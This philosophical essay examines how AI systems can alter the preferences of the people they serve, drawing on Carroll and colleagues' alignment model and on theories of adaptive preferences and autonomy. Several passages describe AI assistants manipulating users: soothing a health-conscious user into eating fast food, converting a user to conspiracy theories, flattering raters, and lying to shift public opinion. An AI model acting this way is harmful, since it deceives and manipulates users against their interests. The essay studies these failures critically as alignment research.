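AI researchers face the same choice when they design a system to serve someone whose wants it can alter. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. During training, the assistant has learned that soothing users' worries about their health leaves them more satisfied than encouraging them to eat well. It soothes Alice's worries, and she ends up contentedly eating fast food. She would have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the instruction, but she now approves of it.

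Their model builds on the Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent that acts step by step. The process has a set of states that the world can be in, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that scores every step. The agent looks for a policy, meaning a way of choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each possible θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can affect θ as well as the world:

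*P*(next state, next θ | current state, current θ, action)

They call this a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. The same action can score well under one θ and badly under another. They call the problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every θ the person could reach.

In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. At first he does not want to see them, and showing him one scores −100. But seeing one makes him a conspiracy theorist, and each theory after that scores +100. Over three steps, converting him therefore scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. By Bob's original wants, the system should never show him the material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, but by his wants after conversion it should always show it.

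Most people would side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers also fit a story in which the influence seems desirable, such as one where Bob hates his first week of exercise and then comes to love it. The mathematics is identical, so it cannot be what makes the conspiracy case objectionable. Distinguishing the two cases requires a judgement about conspiracy theories and exercise, or about how the system changed Bob's mind.

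Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system. They differ mainly in which wants score each step.

| Objective | Wants that score each step | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | The system gains by creating wants that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Early objections count for nothing, so even one step of influence can pay |
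| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | The system can lock in early wants |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | The system cannot aim to improve on that path, and may still push the person off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at that step, provided wants develop as they would have without the system | Doing nothing is often the only policy left |
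| Myopic reward | Those at that step, with no regard for later steps | The system is less capable and can still choose harmful influence |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks as correct | Someone has to justify the choice |
| ParetoUD | All the sets of wants that the person could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only policy that passes |

Several of these resemble existing methods. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time are close to real-time reward, because each click expresses what the user wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers is close to final reward, because the raters judge each answer after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues suggest this could help explain why chatbots flatter people.

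Initial reward looks safer because the system gains nothing directly from changing the wants that score it, but it can still lead to harmful influence. A therapy chatbot that served the preferences a patient had when he arrived would encourage unhealthy patterns of thought if he approved of them then, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Initial reward can also push people away from their original wants. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek strongly wants to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that scored every step by his original ambition would urge him to become a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he became.

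Limiting how far ahead the system plans can avoid some of these problems, but it can also encourage other kinds of influence. Suppose a user's satisfaction averages 5 points a day now and would average 6 if the system changed her wants, but making the change would lose 30 points. The increase makes up for this loss after 30 days, so a system planning a week ahead would leave her wants alone and one planning a year ahead would change them. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for real-time reward in a simple class of cases with two possible reward functions, a system that plans far enough ahead will always choose influence that brings a lasting increase in average reward. A system that considers only the next click, however, may choose clickbait because it ignores the later loss of the user's trust.

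ParetoUD, their own proposal, resembles the rule that old and new wants must agree. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if every reward function the person could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction. The system must choose one of these policies such that switching to any other that scores higher on one reward function would lower the score on another. This permits some influence. For example, a tutor could change what a pupil enjoys, as long as all the pupil's possible selves would rate this at least as highly as having no tutor.

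However, under this rule, wants that nobody has yet can limit what the system may do. If Bob could become a conspiracy theorist, the system must satisfy the wants he would then have, even while he is still sceptical. It could not teach him to check sources if the person he might have become would have hated the lessons. The more ways a system could change someone, the more possible wants it must satisfy, and the less it may do.

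The comparison with inaction uses a counterfactual baseline, so the baseline includes every other influence on the person. If an AI system did nothing, the public might return to state television. Carroll and colleagues think their model could extend to groups by letting θ stand for a group's changing combined preferences, but anyone building such a model would have to decide how to combine individual preferences as well as which moment's preferences to judge by.

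*Constructive Alignment*, which builds on this model, objects that inaction always passes the ParetoUD test, so a system that followed it would often do nothing. It proposes letting the system pursue an estimate of the person's well-being within five constraints:

- It should not create too much conflict between people's short-term wants and their longer-term values.
- People should not come to regret the course that events took.
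- It should not change their preferences too much or too fast.
- It should not increase factual errors in beliefs that shape their preferences.
- When it is unsure what people want, it should keep their options open.

These constraints would catch some cases that a single standard misses. If Alice's assistant soothed her by telling her that fast food was harmless, it would break the rule about factual errors, even though she approves of the result. But the constraint on regret uses the preferences people have at the end, so on its own it could be satisfied by changing their preferences so thoroughly that they don't regret the change.

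The limit on preference change is meant to prevent this. It caps the distance between the preferences expected under the system and those expected under some baseline policy, both at each step and summed over time. A shift of 2 points that lasts for 50 steps adds 100 points to the sum, while a shift of 20 points that fades after one step adds only 20. A small but lasting improvement in someone's tastes could therefore exceed the cap on the sum when a large, brief swing would not.

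These constraints also do not determine which baseline to use. The paper suggests minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. It accepts that a baseline without intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. It concludes that once preferences can change, designers need further moral commitments to say which changes are improvements.

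### Preferences about preferences

We could look for those commitments in people's own views about what they should want. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or how they should change. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, describe someone who enjoys a film but wishes he didn't, and say that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that made the film viewer keener on such films would go against his meta-preference, while one that got the mushroom-hater to enjoy mushrooms would give that person a taste they want to have.

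This helps with cases that an experiment alone cannot decide. An experiment might show that a recommender caused two users to like opera, but not that one had always hoped to like it and the other resents the change. Some researchers have tried to penalise recommenders for shifting preferences more than they would shift naturally, but Ashton and Franklin object that this would block welcome changes too. They add that people care how their preferences change. Someone may be glad to develop a taste for opera by taking a course but object if an app produces the same taste by secretly adjusting what it plays. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender able to predict such effects should ask first, much as film ratings warn viewers what they are about to see.

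Meta-preferences, or what people want to want, may be more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant can make someone want a burger without changing her wish to be healthy. But a chronic illness can change meta-preferences, and perhaps a recommender can too. Ashton and Franklin concede that a system might alter users' meta-preferences and then change their preferences with their apparent consent. Alice's assistant might do this by persuading her that she ought to stop worrying about her health.

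The problem of choosing between old and new standards then arises again for meta-preferences. If the villagers once hoped always to love dancing but are now glad to have outgrown it, their old and new meta-preferences conflict over television just as their preferences do. Asking people what they think of their meta-preferences adds another level, and the answers may keep changing. Recording people's meta-preferences before they use a system would at least prevent the system from being judged by meta-preferences it had shaped. But it would also permanently favor whatever upbringing or advertising had produced the recorded ones. Many people also have no particular wish about how their views on, say, carbon taxes should develop.

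The AI researcher Nora Ammann asks instead whether a change in someone's values came about legitimately. Her approach emphasises how far people direct the change themselves. A clear case of self-directed change is what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. For example, a student might take a classical music class because she hopes to learn to appreciate the music. She cannot yet value it as she will later, but she is working towards it. If someone had isolated her from her friends and played her the same music until she gave in, she might have acquired the same taste illegitimately.

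Ammann's approach avoids choosing between old and new wants by answering a different question. Legitimacy bears on whether the influencer wronged someone, while the before-and-after tests bear on whether the person gained. A student can freely work her way into a miserable career, and a lie can leave someone with a sensible preference, as when the doctor frightened his patient into a useful vaccination. Ammann's approach also needs an account of which influences leave people in charge of the change. Carroll and colleagues cite her work when they note how hard this is to specify, and they designed ParetoUD partly to avoid specifying it.

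### Yardsticks that do not depend on current wants

Some economists hope to find a stable set of preferences beneath the changeable ones. They treat a shopper's inconsistent choices as errors caused by inattention, lack of information or weak self-control, and try to work out what she would choose without them. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized this approach, which they called "preference purification", in a 2016 article. In their view, it assumes that every person contains an inner rational agent whose consistent preferences are blocked by human psychology, but psychologists have not found such an agent.

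The standard example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whichever comes first, cake or fruit. A purifier would ask which one a customer really prefers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden replied that even a customer with perfect information, attention and self-control might want cake more when it is in front of him. This need not be a mistake, just as it is not a mistake to want soup more on a cold day. Removing his errors would then leave two preferences, and the purifier would need some other reason to choose between them.

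Their argument is consistent with people making mistakes. If a customer with a nut allergy takes the cake because it is falsely labelled nut-free, correcting the label reveals something about what he wants. The difficulty arises when he has all the facts right and his wants still depend on his surroundings. The villagers are also in this situation. They know what dancing and television are like, so correcting their errors might change none of the four ratings.

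Sugden proposes judging people's opportunities instead of how well they satisfy their preferences. Under his 2004 opportunity criterion, people are better off when they have more options, whatever they turn out to want. A cafeteria that adds fruit while still selling cake improves its customers' opportunities, even if their choice between the two depends on the display. By this standard, the television mast helped the villagers as long as they could still go dancing. If the dances ended because too few people came, those who still wanted to dance lost an opportunity, and so did anyone who might have wanted to later.

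Because the criterion ignores what people want, no one can pass it by changing people's wants. It is also little help in judging influence that leaves people's options unchanged. Suppose an AI assistant secretly steers millions of people towards one brand of phone while every other brand stays on sale at the same price. Their opportunities are the same as before, but many people would call this manipulation. A defender of the criterion could reply that someone who does not know about an option, or has heard lies about it, does not really have it. But the criterion would then need a standard for how well people must understand an option to have it.

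John Rawls proposed a different measure in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He compared people's shares of primary goods, which he thought they would want whatever else they wanted: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. If propaganda persuades citizens to give up their right to vote, they are worse off by this measure even if they are happy without it.

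Critics have questioned whether the list is as neutral as it looks. Money is more useful to an ambitious banker than to a monk, so a measure that counts it may favour societies in which people want the things that money buys. Amartya Sen objected that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. A wheelchair user, for example, may need more income than someone else to get to work. Many of the political preferences at issue in claims of collective manipulation also have little to do with how much of these goods anyone has. A public may have the same liberties, opportunities and average income whether it comes to favour protecting a forest or building a railway.

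## Are adaptive preferences a mark of corrupted wants?

Comparing old wants with new ones leaves out how the change came about. Some philosophers think certain causes make a preference suspect, even if people are happy with it afterwards. The best-known example is adaptation, in which people stop wanting something because they cannot have it.

In "Sour grapes", a chapter of Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), the philosopher Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people adjust to what they expect to get. In the fable behind the title, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. A utilitarian who judges arrangements by how well they satisfy wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him. But the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he expects not to get them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from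 him.

### What counts as adaptation

Elster describes adaptation as a causal process that people undergo without noticing. Wanting what one cannot get is painful, and an unconscious drive relieves the pain by making the unavailable option seem less attractive.

Elster distinguishes adaptation from character planning, which is changing one's wants on purpose. He thinks a Stoic who notices that an ambition is making him miserable, and trains himself to give it up, can remain autonomous. In a disappointing marriage, a character planner is more likely to learn to appreciate his wife's good points, while someone who adapted is more likely to dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down. Adaptation also tends to go too far, leaving people wanting less than they could get.

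Learning can look like adaptation too. Suppose a farm labourer moves to a city reluctantly and comes to prefer it. Moving back to the farm will probably restore his old preference if he has only got used to the city, but will not by itself restore it if he has learned what city life offers. Elster therefore treats easy reversal as a sign of adaptation. But a lasting change does not prove that someone has learned anything, since addictions can last too.

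In precommitment, the want comes before the restriction. If a couple marries partly so that neither can leave on a whim, their wish to stay together explains why they limited their options. Years later, the wish might persist because leaving is difficult.

Elster also distinguishes adaptation from manipulation by other people. He thinks subjects come to want little because constant frustration would be unbearable. Their contentment is convenient for their rulers, but he doubts that rulers can produce it on purpose. A public can therefore have adaptive preferences even if no one has manipulated it.

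Elster tentatively proposes a test for autonomous preferences. Let *P*₁ mean "preferred to" when one set of options is available, and *P*₂ mean the same when another set is available. For autonomous preferences, there should be no options *x* and *y* such that:

*x P*₁ *y* and *y P*₂ *x*

Losing an option may make someone indifferent between things she used to rank, or lead her to rank things she used to treat alike, but it should not reverse her ranking. Elster imagines a free man who would rather be a civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, where he can only be a prisoner or a guard, he would rather be a guard than a prisoner or a civilian. Such a reversal is a reason to suspect adaptation but does not prove it, because he could also have learned something about the options.

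### The Industrial Revolution as a test case

Elster applied his argument to a whole public by asking whether Britain's Industrial Revolution was a good thing. He supposed that it raised people's wants faster than their ability to satisfy them. The numbers below are invented to fit his assumptions.

| | Before industry | Early industry | Richer industrial society |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the old wants | 10 | 7 | 6 |
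| By the new wants | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Before industry, people rate their lives at 10 and would not choose either of the other two societies. In the early industrial society, they rate their lives at 7, envy the richer society and would hate to go back. A utilitarian who knows only how people rank the three societies gets one answer from the old wants and another from the new, as with the village that took up television.

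For the sake of argument, Elster also considers a utilitarian who can compare ratings across the two rows. This utilitarian must prefer life before industry to early industry, because 10 is more than 7. Elster finds this unacceptable, because the earlier contentment depended on people adapting to how little they could get. In his view, a large gain in autonomy can be worth some loss of satisfaction. If it never were, he argues, we might as well solve social problems by giving everyone tranquillisers.

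Elster admits a gap in this argument. Early industrial workers might have been frustrated because they had unrealistic hopes of getting ahead, and a utilitarian could discount frustration that rests on a false belief. In a 1949 study of American soldiers, frustration over promotion was greater in the services where the chances of promotion were better. Perhaps these soldiers expected too much, or perhaps soldiers with poor prospects had stopped wanting promotion, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

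### Contentment in deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry about adaptation because it can hide poverty and oppression. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon quotes Sen's examples of the "hopeless beggar", the "dominated housewife" and the "hardened unemployed", who take pleasure in small mercies and suppress their suffering in order to survive. If a government measures welfare by satisfaction, it may conclude that such people need little help. Sen and Williams similarly argue in their introduction that someone living under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, even though freedom could still be valuable to them.

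Sen and Nussbaum propose judging people's lives partly by their capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. Nussbaum does not regard all adaptation as harmful. A child who stops wishing to fly like a bird has adapted to reality and is better off for it. Her list of basic capabilities lets her distinguish this from a woman's acceptance of violence, even if the two are psychologically similar.

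The deprived people in these examples may not have changed what they want. Nussbaum writes about Vasanti, an Indian woman who thought her husband's abuse was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, points out that Vasanti hates the abuse and has resigned herself to it, rather than coming to prefer it. A utilitarian who knew this would still count her wish for it to stop.

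Breakey is probably right about Vasanti, but officials who judge what people want by what they choose or complain about will still miss her wish. Begon suggests asking what people would want if they had better options. A disabled student may decide against university because the buildings and staff would not accommodate her, yet say that she would gladly attend an accessible one. This question works less well for someone who has come to believe that university is not for people like him, because he might turn down the accessible university too.

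### Hidden causes and reflective endorsement

Elster's own book, *Sour grapes*, quotes La Fontaine's version of the fable, which ends by asking whether the fox's response was better than complaining. There is a good case that it was. Breakey argues that a person who wants the unattainable faces disappointment, fear, the discomfort of the unmet want and conflict with her other aims. Giving up the want can also make her more independent, since anyone who controls the thing she wants has power over her. In Breakey's view, the fox could sensibly have stopped wanting the grapes, and his mistake was to decide without evidence that they were sour.

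Elster thinks that adaptation undermines autonomy, but he defines autonomy as whatever remains once we exclude adaptation and other bad ways of forming desires. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this is circular. The problem also cannot be just that adaptation is unconscious, because people do not consciously make themselves hungry, and nobody thinks hunger undermines autonomy.

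Colburn proposes that the problem is covert influence, which must stay hidden to work. He borrows the example of a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. Audience members want ice cream in the interval and think they want it for its merits. If one of them learned about the advertisements, she would either find another reason to want ice cream or see her desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the advertisements alone could no longer explain a preference she sincerely accepted. Similarly, the fox could not go on thinking the grapes were sour if he knew his only reason for thinking so was that he could not reach them.

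Colburn's account explains why character planning differs from adaptive preference formation, since a Stoic knows he is shaping his own desires. It also doesn't count most ordinary influences as corrupting. A woman may never have noticed that she took up the harp because her mother loved music, but learning this need not make her doubt that playing it is worthwhile.

In *Colburn on Covert Influences* (Bruckner, 2011), the philosopher Donald Bruckner replies that a covert cause does not show that anything is wrong with the resulting preference. He distinguishes what causes a preference from what justifies it. The cinema-goer may find out about the advertisements and decide that ice cream is still a good idea. Bruckner holds that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, considering both what she wants and how she came to want it. Breakey gives the example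 of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child, hoping to make a fortune from it. She now loves the game for the exercise and competition, and banning her from playing would be a loss to her.

Colburn's best reply is that once the cinema-goer has found her own reasons, the advertisements no longer fully explain her preference. Her preference may be autonomous now, but this does not show that it was autonomous before. He and Bruckner agree about many cases. Begon describes a woman who gave up on becoming a scientist because a sexist teacher subtly undermined her. If she found out, she would reject the teacher's view of women and might reconsider her choice, so her preference would fail both tests. Colburn and Bruckner disagree mainly about preferences that people have never examined but would keep if they did.

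Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, makes the stronger claim that satisfying a preference makes a person's life go better only if the preference has no covert explanation. This is harder to accept, because the ice cream may improve the cinema-goer's evening even if she never learns why she wanted it.

A more serious difficulty for both philosophers is that oppression can shape reflection too. Begon considers a woman who has absorbed a whole set of sexist beliefs and accepts her exclusion from politics because she thinks that women belong at home. She knows this is her reason and endorses it. Colburn could object that her beliefs about women themselves have a covert cause, but her parents and teachers may have taught them quite openly. (Enoch instead considers whether injustice produced the preference.)

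Bruckner can reply that a woman's adaptive preference may be rational even if her situation is unjust. Breakey's distinction between consent and distribution supports this reply. If she has adapted to a society that bars women from paid work, others should respect her preference when deciding what they may do to her, for example by not forcing her into a job. But her preference does not justify denying jobs to her daughters, who might want them if they had the chance. This distinction preserves Elster's objection to utilitarianism without requiring any fault in how the woman thinks.

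### Flourishing, and whether adaptation matters at all

The philosopher Serene Khader bases her account of adaptive preferences on human flourishing instead of autonomy. In her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, if she formed it in conditions that hinder flourishing, and if she would probably change it in better ones. Khader can therefore criticise a woman's acceptance of deprivation even if the woman endorses it.

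Khader warns against treating deprived people as dupes. She objects that autonomy-based theories imply, without good evidence, that people with adaptive preferences reflect less than everyone else. Someone can reason well about terrible options, as in Begon's example of a woman who chooses genital cutting because she needs it to marry and needs marriage for economic security. She may understand her situation better than the foreign aid worker who wants to correct her.

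However, somebody has to decide what flourishing requires, and they may get it wrong. Disabled people rate their well-being about as highly as other people do, and sometimes higher. Many non-disabled people find this hard to believe and are tempted to dismiss it as adaptation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes warns that misapplying the concept in this way can entrench prejudices.

Khader's third condition offers some protection, because it is a prediction that can turn out to be false. If disabled people get accessible buildings and good support but still don't want a cure, their preference does not meet the condition. Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, suggests judging people's options instead of their preferences. A critic can then object that a woman had no decent alternative to marriage without telling her she was wrong to marry.

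But if flourishing and decent options explain what is wrong, it is unclear why adaptation matters. Dale Dorsey calls adaptive preferences a red herring because, when one is troubling, something other than the adaptation explains why. For instance, a preference for staying with a violent partner may be troubling because the violence is harmful, and the violence would be just as harmful if the preference had some other origin.

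*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) responds that some adaptation involves a distinctive error. Suppose a driver with a long commute cares more about fuel efficiency than about a car's interior. When she learns she cannot buy the efficient car she wanted, she decides the interior mattered more all along. She now has a reason to buy a different car, but her commute is just as long, so she has no reason to change her view of what makes a car good. This is a real mistake, but Dorsey could say that the problem is her bad reasoning. The paper's account also does not explain what is troubling about people who see their situation clearly and make the best of it.

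Adaptation may matter more because it can weaken preferences as evidence. Suppose a town can afford to keep either its library or its buses, and 70% of residents will come to approve of whichever it keeps. If the council closes the library, that later approval does not support closing it over cutting the buses, even if every resident is rational and well off. Dorsey may be right that adaptation does not make a preference bad, but adaptation can still stop the preference from justifying the decision that produced it.

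### Losing options and gaining them

Elster's theory applies most naturally when a public wants less because options have disappeared or seem to have. Imagine that 60% of a country wants a new railway. An AI assistant that most people use for news then wrongly tells them that the state has no legal power to build it. A year later, only 35% want the railway, and many of the others say that trains are noisy and that they never liked them much. Researchers take a random sample and tell half of it that the railway would be legal after all. Support rises to 55% in that half and stays at 35% in the other.

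The rebound suggests people had turned against the railway mostly because they thought they could not have it. But someone who thinks the railway is illegal may tell a survey researcher that the state should not build it while still wishing that it could. So researchers would also need to ask whether people would want the railway if it were legal. If 60% had said yes throughout, the public would have resigned itself to not having the railway without changing its preference.

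The absence of a rebound would be harder to interpret. East Germans, for example, still favoured redistribution more strongly than West Germans decades after communism ended. If they had favoured it only because they could not have a market economy, we might expect the difference to have disappeared sooner. It may have lasted because they had formed lasting habits, or because they judged redistribution to be good.

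Even a full rebound would not show that the assistant had manipulated anyone. If the state really had lost the power to build railways, and the assistant had reported this accurately, people might have lost interest in railways in the same way. The assistant's fault is that it told them something false. But the adaptation undermines the defence that the assistant did no harm because most people no longer want a railway. They may have stopped wanting one only because of what it told them.

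The theory is much less useful when an AI system gives people new options or arguments. Suppose the assistant tells users about a tax on the value of land, which few of them had heard of, and argues for it so well that support rises from 10% to 45%. Users remain free to support the existing taxes. Elster says that if someone wants something and knows she is free to choose otherwise, necessity cannot have shaped her want. The new support for the land tax is therefore not adaptive, even if a hidden sponsor paid the assistant to leave out every argument against it.

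Colburn's test can identify some of what might be wrong here. If the assistant flattered users just before mentioning the tax, and the flattery worked only because they didn't notice it, the flattery was a covert influence. A sound argument, by contrast, can still persuade people who know the assistant is trying to persuade them. Leaving out the tax's costs is less clear, because some users who discovered the omission would change their minds, while others would look up the costs and still support the tax.

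Learning about an option can also reverse adaptation. Some users may have stopped minding the old taxes because they thought no others were possible. When they learn about the land tax, they may become less satisfied with their government, which might cite this as evidence that the assistant had corrupted public opinion. If Elster is right, their earlier contentment is more suspect than their new frustration.

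## Can an unjust history make a preference less a person's own?

When a hidden sponsor pays an AI assistant to promote a land tax, users who come to favour the tax do not have an adaptive preference in Elster's sense, but their support may still be less their own than it seems. To show that it is, a critic must explain what makes any preference a person's own, given that other people helped to form nearly all of them.

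### Endorsing one's own desires

Some accounts of autonomy are morally neutral, meaning that one can apply them without first deciding what is good or just. The best known comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1971 that autonomy depends on how a person's desires fit together. A smoker who gives in to a craving she wants to resist is acting on a desire she does not endorse. A pianist who wants to practise, and is glad that this desire moves her, endorses the desire she acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that Frankfurt requires a person to want, wholeheartedly, that her first desire lead to action. This higher-order desire is a kind of meta-preference.

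But higher-order desires have causes too. A cult might make a recruit want to obey its leader and also make him glad that he wants to. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, points out that severe enough conditioning could give someone a coherent set of desires, and even a coherent life plan, that came entirely from her brainwashers. Adding another level of approval would not settle whether the desires are her own, because the brainwashers could have produced that approval as well.

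Christman therefore looks at how the desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions, which amount to the following:

- The person did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
- Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
- Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

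Suppose a woman realises that she favours a generous welfare state because her father argued for one every night at dinner. By Christman's test, her preference is autonomous if she can think clearly about those dinners and does not mind how they influenced her. She might mind if she learned that he had hidden every newspaper that disagreed with him. Christman's test is about how a preference was formed, whereas Bruckner's is about the resulting preference. A man whose teachers beat Latin into him may be glad that he loves Latin and still object to the beatings, so his love of Latin could pass Bruckner's test and fail Christman's.

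Christman prefers this to a list of forbidden influences because people can choose unusual ways of shaping themselves. He says that for any process on such a list, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices to come about that way. For example, someone might pay a hypnotist to make her enjoy running, and it would be odd to say that she had lost control of her life by doing so.

The hardest case for both Frankfurt and Christman is oppression so deep that the victim approves of it. Enoch describes a woman in a strongly patriarchal community who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She prefers this arrangement, approves of her preference and has no desire at any level that conflicts with it. By Frankfurt's standard, the preference is fully hers. It may be hers by Christman's standard too, because an upbringing that taught her to go hungry could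 also have taught her to see nothing wrong with being raised that way.

Christman can exclude some of these cases. In *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy*, Laura Martin (2024) notes that the woman he imagines as having her autonomy reduced by oppression has no education and lives in a community that punishes her curiosity and trains her for a single role. These conditions could all inhibit self-reflection. But Martin argues that a culture can shape how people understand themselves without punishing anyone. For instance, a man will find it hard to value staying at home with his children if everyone around him treats this as a euphemism for unemployment. Christman's test would no longer be morally neutral if it counted such norms as inhibiting reflection only when they were unjust, and hardly anyone would pass it if it counted all of them.

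Christman accepts that people can be both oppressed and autonomous. He thinks it would be dangerous to make equal relationships a requirement of autonomy, because anyone who chose a life of deference would then lack autonomy by definition. Enoch describes a bleaker reply that Frankfurt could make. If nothing in the woman objects to going hungry, perhaps no self remains whose autonomy the hunger could violate. Her situation would still be bad, but oppression would have shaped her so completely that her choice was as autonomous as any other. Enoch thinks we should accept this only if we can find no better account.

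### Enoch's injustice criterion

Enoch rejects tests that use a preference's content to decide whether it is a person's own. On such a test, the woman's preference would not be her own because malnutrition is bad for her and the division of food is unfair. But if someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preference with a good one, the new preference would still not be fully that person's own. And a woman in a society with no such norm might go hungry for her husband purely out of love, in which case Enoch sees no failure of autonomy. The original example is disturbing because of the community in which the first woman formed her preference, so he looks for the defect in the preference's causal history.

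Enoch could have listed bad causes, such as coercion and manipulation. He doubts, however, that anyone can define these without relying on moral judgements, and a list would not explain why its items undermine autonomy. His explanation is injustice. On his account, a preference is less than fully autonomous if it meets these conditions:

1. Someone, or a social order, violated a person's rights or entitlements.
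2. The victim was, at least typically, the person who has the preference.
3. The violation helped to cause the preference.
4. It did so in the appropriate way, so that the injustice of the circumstances was not incidental to how the preference formed.

The hungry woman's preference meets all of these conditions. The fox's dislike of the grapes does not, because nobody wronged him by letting them grow out of reach. His change of mind may be irrational, but it does not have this defect. Enoch then imagines that the fox could have reached the grapes and was entitled to them, but Aesop took them away because he needed a story. If the fox stopped wanting the grapes as a result, his new preference would be less than autonomous, though his psychology could be the same as in the original fable. The difference lies in how others treated him, as it does with Nozick's moral baseline for coercion.

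The fourth condition is there because of cases like the kidnapped pianist. A kidnapper holds someone for years in a room with a piano and not much else. The prisoner comes to love playing, and still loves it after his release. The kidnapping was a grave injustice, and without it he might never have touched a piano. But Enoch thinks the prisoner's love of playing is his own, because the injustice of his confinement has little to do with how he acquired it. Enoch admits that he cannot fully define the appropriate way and has to rely on judgement about particular cases.

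A preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice was and the larger its part in producing the preference. Enoch thinks a voter's preference may still be autonomous if she heard both a lie and a sound argument, and either would have been enough to convince her. Researchers usually can't measure how much an influence contributed to one person's preference, but they can sometimes estimate this for a population. The study of China's politics textbooks, for example, estimated what share of students the books had persuaded, but could not identify which students. A claim that injustice shaped a public's preferences may therefore be easier to support than the same claim about any one citizen.

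People can also make a defective preference their own. Enoch suggests that they may first have to understand how it arose and then endorse it. Their motives for endorsing it must not have the same defect, or the hungry woman's approval would be enough to make her preference her own.

Her preference can be less than autonomous even if no one should overrule it. Enoch distinguishes living by one's own deep commitments from having the final say over one's life. Injustice has damaged the first in her case, but she still has the second, and forcing her to eat would take it away. Others do have one less reason to leave her choice alone, and Enoch thinks consent can lose some of its force in the same way. Suppose someone lies to a young musician about her prospects, so she turns to philosophy and gives away her instruments. Her consent may not fully entitle the recipient to take them, even if the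 recipient didn't tell the lie.

Khader's *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) criticises accounts on which people can be autonomous only if their social conditions meet some moral standard. She argues that such accounts have perverse results when autonomy is also supposed to limit paternalism. Enoch's account concerns past rather than present conditions, but it faces a similar worry, since the people most affected by injustice would have the least protection from interference. Enoch calls his conclusion dangerous, but replies that losing one reason against interference does not create a reason for it, and that interventions often fail. An official may also be unable to tell a defective preference from a sensible choice among bad options.

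Combined with a demanding theory of justice, Enoch's criterion would imply that few people's preferences are fully autonomous. Enoch accepts this and says that the fault would lie with politics, not with his theory. He also doesn't have to treat the preferences people had before some new influence as sound. *Constructive Alignment* cites feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes existing preferences about work, care and obedience. Suppose decades of state propaganda have taught a public to despise a minority, and an AI assistant then uses invented stories to make people more tolerant. By Enoch's criterion, both the old preferences and the new ones may be defective, each because of its own history. A critic can therefore object to the assistant's lies without defending the public's earlier preferences.

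### Oppression that leaves autonomy intact

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, agrees with Enoch that the history of a preference matters more than its content, but doubts that preferences formed under oppression always lack autonomy. He imagines a gay man in a severely homophobic society who likes to solve his problems alone. He cannot stop street attacks and police intimidation alone, so he reluctantly joins a group of activists. Their commitment to collective action irritates him at first, but over time it gives his life meaning. He would now fight alongside them even if he could win alone. Oppression caused this change by making individual success impossible, yet Pettigrew hesitates to say that the man's new preference is not autonomous.

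Pettigrew's other example is a society that believes men are naturally wise and so never criticises or restrains boys. It gives girls plenty of freedom but corrects them when they are selfish, cruel or violent, much as many good parents would. The men grow up with rotten values and the women with sound ones. This society treats women unjustly by regarding them as less capable of governing themselves, but Pettigrew is reluctant to conclude that the women's better values are less their own.

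Enoch has a fairly good reply about the women. Scolding a girl for cruelty doesn't violate her rights, so the part of her upbringing that gave her sound values may not have been unjust to her, even if her society was unjust to her in other ways. Pettigrew could answer that scolding her because she is a girl does wrong her. Enoch could then say that this reason was incidental, since the same scolding in an equal society would have given her the same values.

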